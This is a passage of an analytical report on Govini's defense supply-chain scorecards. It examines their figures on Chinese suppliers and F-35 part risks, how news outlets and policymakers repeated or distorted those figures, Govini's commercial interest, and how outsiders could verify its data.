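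The risks aren't actually independent, since one troubled supplier may make dozens of parts for the same weapon, but this doesn't change the expected number of at-risk parts. The Pentagon tracks about 40,000 parts on the F-35. If they resemble the parts in Govini's sample, nearly 20,000 have at least one risk factor and between 2,800 and 5,200 have two or more. A program office can't investigate 20,000 parts at once, so it needs to know which would ground the aircraft and how soon.

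### What federal records show about origin

GAO published its report on foreign suppliers in July 2025, shortly after the scorecard. It examined the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's main database of contracts, and found that about 96 percent of the money the Pentagon committed to goods from fiscal 2020 through 2024 was for goods recorded as originating in the US. Breaking Defense calculated that only 36.7 percent of Tier 1 suppliers were American.

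Both figures can be right, because GAO's covers dollars and finished products, while the other covers companies one step further down the supply chain. The legal definition of an American product also allows many foreign components. For deliveries from 2024 through 2028, a manufactured product generally counts as domestic if it was made in the US and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. Foreign components can therefore make up almost 35 percent of that cost while the product is still recorded as American. Commercial off-the-shelf products don't have to pass the cost test.

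The database listed the US as the origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 contracts, yet some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets. The Pentagon learned of the magnets because Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, reported them. An official told GAO that production stopped for six months while the company replaced them. That delay helps explain why suppliers may not want to look closely at their own sources. When the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and supplies for the military, surveyed 63 suppliers, 22 refused or didn't respond and only five gave complete answers.

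Federal records contain little about lower-tier suppliers, so Govini's figures on Chinese suppliers must rest largely on commercial data. Commercial supply chain tools usually draw on company filings, shipping documents, press releases and membership lists of industry groups, according to GAO. Some officials found such tools useful for spotting changes in ownership and links between companies. But when the Air Force tested three of them in 2024, their maps of supply chains were only 60 to 70 percent accurate. The tools reported risks that didn't exist and missed some suppliers. GAO didn't name the three, so the result may not apply to Ark.

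Errors of this size would leave the Chinese share about the same if wrong links affected companies from every country equally. Missing suppliers are a bigger concern, because a Chinese manufacturer that sells through an American distributor can easily look American. The true share could therefore be higher than Govini's figure, even if the broad definition of a supplier makes that figure too high for any particular weapon.

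Better data would have to come from the contractors. GAO recommended that the Pentagon test contract terms requiring contractors to report where their goods come from, and the Pentagon agreed. Some officials thought suppliers already had the information in their inventory systems and could provide it cheaply, while others expected large costs. In July 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start writing rules requiring contractors to list the components and materials in critical supply chains, tier by tier, back to their origins. His adviser Peter Navarro justified the order in *Peace through secure supply chains* (2026) by saying that the government often sees only the first or second tier of a major program's supply chain, which may be five or six tiers deep. Most of the order's requirements for contractors can't take effect until the Pentagon turns them into regulations or contract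 clauses, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Many such requirements already exist. Caldwell (2026), in *The Pentagon Doesn't Need to Reinvent Supply Chain Transparency*, described them as an "overlapping mess" and recommended that the Pentagon borrow methods from industry groups that already trace minerals and textiles. If the new lists arrive, someone could then check how many of the 534 Chinese companies in Govini's nuclear count supply anything that goes into a missile, bomber or submarine.

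## How the press and policymakers have used the reports

Most people who know Govini's supplier figures probably got them from a news story. Coverage of the 2025 edition shows how much a figure can change between the report and the news story.

### From the briefing to the headline

Dougherty presented the scorecard to reporters in June 2025. The most careful account of it is Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 ‘Tier 1’ subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese firms* (2025), which notes that the outlet, not Govini, calculated the overall Chinese share of 9.3 percent. The article wrongly states, however, that no country is home to more Tier 1 suppliers than China. By its own figures, the US has almost four times as many.

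EurAsian Times evidently had the scorecard, since it printed supplier counts that Breaking Defense didn't. But it credited the 9.3 percent to Govini and described the companies as "primary contractors, or Tier 1 suppliers", so readers would conclude that nearly a tenth of the companies the Pentagon hires directly are Chinese. It also wrote of China "filing" more than 200,000 nuclear patents in 2024, while Breaking Defense wrote of patents issued, and many applications never become patents. The Week rounded the share up to 10 percent, but it correctly explained what a Tier 1 supplier is and credited Breaking Defense with the breakdown by mission.

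In *America's Defense Supply Chain Challenge*, the defense analyst Laird (2025) thanked Breaking Defense for the quotations, but put two of the reporter's own sentences in quotation marks and attributed them to Dougherty. The reporter wrote that a war with China would be much worse than the strain of supplying Ukraine, and that almost any ship or aircraft must contain several at-risk parts. The second claim is only an inference from the number of parts in a weapon, but it carries more weight when it seems to come from the head of the company that has the data.

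In July, *Govini Report Warns U.S. Defense Supply Chains Lag Behind Rivals* (2025), from the small outlet OpenVoiceNews, described Govini as a technology company. A month later, the outlet's *U.S. Defense Industry Faces Risk from Chinese Supply Chain Ties, Watchdog Warns* (2025) attributed the same findings to a "government-affiliated watchdog", as if they came from a public auditor like GAO. It also described the Chinese companies as companies with "connections to Chinese entities", which could include many American companies.

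Neither Breaking Defense nor the writers who repeated its 9.3 percent figure mentioned that Govini had reported almost the same share five years earlier. According to Censer's *Govini* (2020), an article for Inside Defense, the Chinese share of suppliers in critical industries was 9 percent in 2019, up from 6 percent in 2010. China's share appears to have barely changed since 2019, though the two reports may define it differently.

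The 2020 coverage focused instead on growth in the number of Chinese suppliers. Govini counted 655 in 2019, up 420 percent since 2010. Defense One (2020) reported that the data came from over 1,000 Pentagon vendors in 100 industries. Dougherty told Censer that the findings surprised her and that she didn't think anybody had known the numbers would look like this.

The percentages in Censer's article make the rise less startling. An increase of 420 percent to 655 means Govini's count started at about 126 Chinese suppliers. If these were 6 percent of all suppliers in 2010, and the 655 were 9 percent in 2019, the whole list grew from about 2,100 companies to about 7,300. Had China's share stayed at 6 percent, its count would still have risen from 126 to nearly 440, an increase of about 250 percent. So roughly half of the headline growth, or more, comes from the growth of the whole list. Contractors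 may have taken on that many new suppliers, or the commercial databases may have come to cover more of the existing ones.

Govini's news page also collects press coverage of the company, including a Forbes article, Tegler's *America’s Carriers Rely on Chinese Chips, Our Depleted Munitions Too* (2024). The title suggests chips made in China, whereas *Numbers Matter* refers more loosely to semiconductors that "depend on Chinese suppliers".

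### Who cites the figures, and for what

The clearest citations in policy debates come from people who already held the view the figures support. *Is the Pentagon Too Dependent On Chinese-Made Supplies?*, a commentary on the 2020 report in The National Interest, calls the 420 percent figure a "wake-up call" but adds that none of it should surprise anyone who has followed defense spending and manufacturing for three decades.

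The Alliance for American Manufacturing, a lobby group for domestic industry, quoted *Numbers Matter* at length, including the figures on semiconductors and electronics and Govini's prediction that 25 well-planned attacks could cripple much of the American capacity to build advanced weapons. It also pointed out that a report it had commissioned in 2013 reached similar conclusions. Govini's main proposals were to buy more weapons, give manufacturers incentives and set up a Pentagon office to study China's defense industry. The Alliance also called for Buy America conditions on public money for industry and stronger trade enforcement against dumped goods.

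Govini's figures only weakly support the first of these. Domestic-content rules usually measure content by cost, so a product can meet them even if it contains a cheap but critical Chinese part. Buy America conditions could still bring back factories, which is what the Alliance mostly wants, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the dependencies Govini describes.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the 2025 figure to argue for closer checks on who owns defense suppliers. Kakutani (2025), in *U.S. Must Extract China From Defense-Industry’s Supply Chains*, cited Govini's "nearly one in 10" and suggested that the real number may be higher. In a fiscal 2020 law, Congress had told the Pentagon to vet companies for foreign ownership and influence before they receive contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million, but the Pentagon still hadn't issued the final rule. Kakutani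 urged it to issue the rule quickly and to stop exempting suppliers of certain commercial products, such as drones.

Here too, the remedy doesn't quite address what the figure measures. Kakutani's main example is a New York maker of aircraft parts whose owner, according to the article, belongs to groups involved in Chinese influence operations. Govini seems to sort suppliers by location, so it would probably count this company as American. Ownership vetting would catch companies like this one, but many of the openly Chinese suppliers in Govini's count may sell too little to reach the $5 million threshold.

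Official citations are harder to find. In December 2024, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on Govini's subject, at which members discussed Chinese export bans on gallium and germanium and the Pentagon's use of Chinese metal castings. Nobody mentioned Govini in the oral session, according to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy* (2024). The White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, doesn't cite Govini either. It covers two topics from the scorecards, the concentration of contracts and China's lead in military patents, but takes its figures from academic researchers, the Pentagon and the research organization RAND.

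The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has made proposals that would suit Govini well. Its *U.S. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Resilience* (2022) recommends a government unit to map critical supply chains continuously. It also proposes that suppliers in critical sectors disclose all tiers of their contractors, and lose eligibility for government contracts if they can't do so within three years. Neither the key findings nor the recommendations mention Govini. These are only a few documents, and other committees or congressional researchers may well have cited the scorecards.

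The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* also sets out a stricter idea of vulnerability than a count of suppliers can capture. It says the US is most exposed when it depends heavily on Chinese content, the product is essential and hard to substitute, other suppliers are lacking, production elsewhere would take long to expand, and stockpiling is difficult. The Tier 1 shares relate only to the first condition, and only loosely. Govini's part risk factors are closer to these conditions, since they include long lead times and poor supplier availability. Defense Daily opened its story with them, but the rest of the press gave them much less attention than the Tier 1 shares.

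The scorecard may be influential despite its few citations, since an official who looks up a supplier in Ark has no reason to cite the scorecard afterwards. Govini also has direct access to the people it wants to persuade. Top officers attended its third annual summit in Washington in February 2025, where Dougherty listed three things the Pentagon must do to deter or win a war, starting with the supply chain, according to Govini's *Resilient Capabilities, Enduring Strength* (2025).

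It is much harder to show that the reports changed a policy. Congress wrote the ownership-vetting requirement before Govini published its 2020 count of Chinese suppliers. In 2022, the commission proposed disclosure of all supplier tiers, well before the 2025 scorecard and President Trump's 2026 order on the same subject. Govini's figures have given advocates a memorable number to cite for proposals that already existed.

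### Govini's commercial interest

Govini sells software for the problems its reports describe. In 2019, the year before its report on Chinese suppliers, it received a five-year, $400 million Pentagon contract for data and analysis on spending, supply chains and acquisitions. It also has a place on a supply-chain contract with a $919 million ceiling on orders, though it is not guaranteed that amount.

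A skeptic could argue that a company in Govini's position will find brittle supply chains whatever the data look like. Govini could do this without inventing anything, because it chooses what counts as a supplier, which risks count as significant and which number goes into the press release. A broad definition makes the reported problem bigger, which also makes the report a better advertisement.

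In Govini's defense, the same business gives it data and experience that few others have. Federal records contain little about lower-tier suppliers, so anyone studying those suppliers needs commercial data and people who know how to match it to contracts. Govini's customers can also check Ark against what they know about their own programs, but these checks are private because the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the errors it finds.

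Some of Govini's statements were also less alarming than they could have been. Dougherty doubted that the Pentagon should remove every Chinese supplier. The 2025 scorecard put China's military spending in 2024 at $236 billion, close to Beijing's official budget. The White House chapter cites a Pentagon estimate that true spending is 40 to 90 percent above the official level, or roughly $330 billion to $450 billion. Govini could have used a figure from that higher range and cited the Pentagon as its source.

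Commercial interest is also normal in this debate. Two of the three witnesses at the House hearing worked for technology companies, and one of them, Chris Brose of the weapons maker Anduril, recommended buying large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, which Anduril makes. Committees can allow for a witness's interest because they know who pays the witness and can question the argument. Govini's interest doesn't discredit its figures, but it is a good reason to want to see how the company produced them, especially where a choice of definition could make them larger.

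### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Journalists and policymakers mostly can't check the scorecard's figures. Someone with time and a copy of the taxonomy could rebuild part of the spending totals from public contract records. To check the supplier figures, they would also need Govini's list of vendors, its commercial databases and its rules for matching company names. The full scorecard may explain more than the press coverage does, but two news outlets disagree on which ally leads among nuclear suppliers. Breaking Defense named Great Britain, while EurAsian Times' counts put Canada ahead by 405 to 366.

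Govini's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the 2020 report, the number of Chinese suppliers more than quintupled between 2010 and 2019. In *Numbers Matter*, according to Nadaner, it quadrupled between 2005 and 2020. If both described the same suppliers, the number would have had to fall before 2010 or drop sharply in 2020. The 655 Chinese suppliers that Govini found across 100 industries in 2019 are also not many more than the 534 it found in the nuclear mission alone in 2024. The samples or definitions must have changed, so combining these numbers would not give a reliable trend.

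RAND has taken a more open approach. In 2022, its researcher Cortney Weinbaum and colleagues published a study of China's defense industry, using a method they meant others to apply to other countries. The White House chapter uses their patent figures, which are adjusted for quality. By this measure, the US received fewer than 400 military patents in 2019 and China more than 500. EurAsian Times, citing the scorecard, reported about 50,000 American and over 200,000 Chinese patents for the nuclear mission alone. The US patent office grants a little over 300,000 patents a year in all fields, so if the 50,000 are American grants, Govini assigned about one in six of them to nuclear weapons. It must count almost any patent in the fields that the mission draws on.

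Both counts put China ahead, but by about five to four in one case and four to one in the other. Readers can check RAND's result by examining the adjustment for quality, but to check Govini's they would need to know which patents it put in each mission.

The Reagan Institute, a Washington policy organization, publishes the indicators behind its 2026 report card on the national security innovation base, so readers can see what went into a grade and work out whether it would change without an indicator they consider irrelevant. Grades are cruder than percentages, though, and the choice of indicators is a matter of judgment.

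The U.S.-China commission's 2022 recommendations on supply chains include a public database of import dependence for every product. Import dependence is usually calculated by dividing imports by domestic consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. If American factories make $60 million worth of a component, and the country imports $50 million and exports $10 million, consumption is $100 million and import dependence is 50 percent. Anyone could repeat this calculation from official statistics, but it wouldn't show which components end up in missiles. Contractor lists would show that, but they are supposed to be confidential under the commission's plan, so some secrecy is unavoidable whoever collects the data.

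Govini could make its figures much easier to trust without giving away its database. It could publish its definition of a Tier 1 supplier, say whether it counts a company once or once per mission, and let an outside reviewer check a random sample of its supplier links. If the reviewer checked 200 links and found 70 percent correct, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. That would be enough to tell whether Ark does better than the three unnamed tools that the Air Force found to be 60 to 70 percent accurate.
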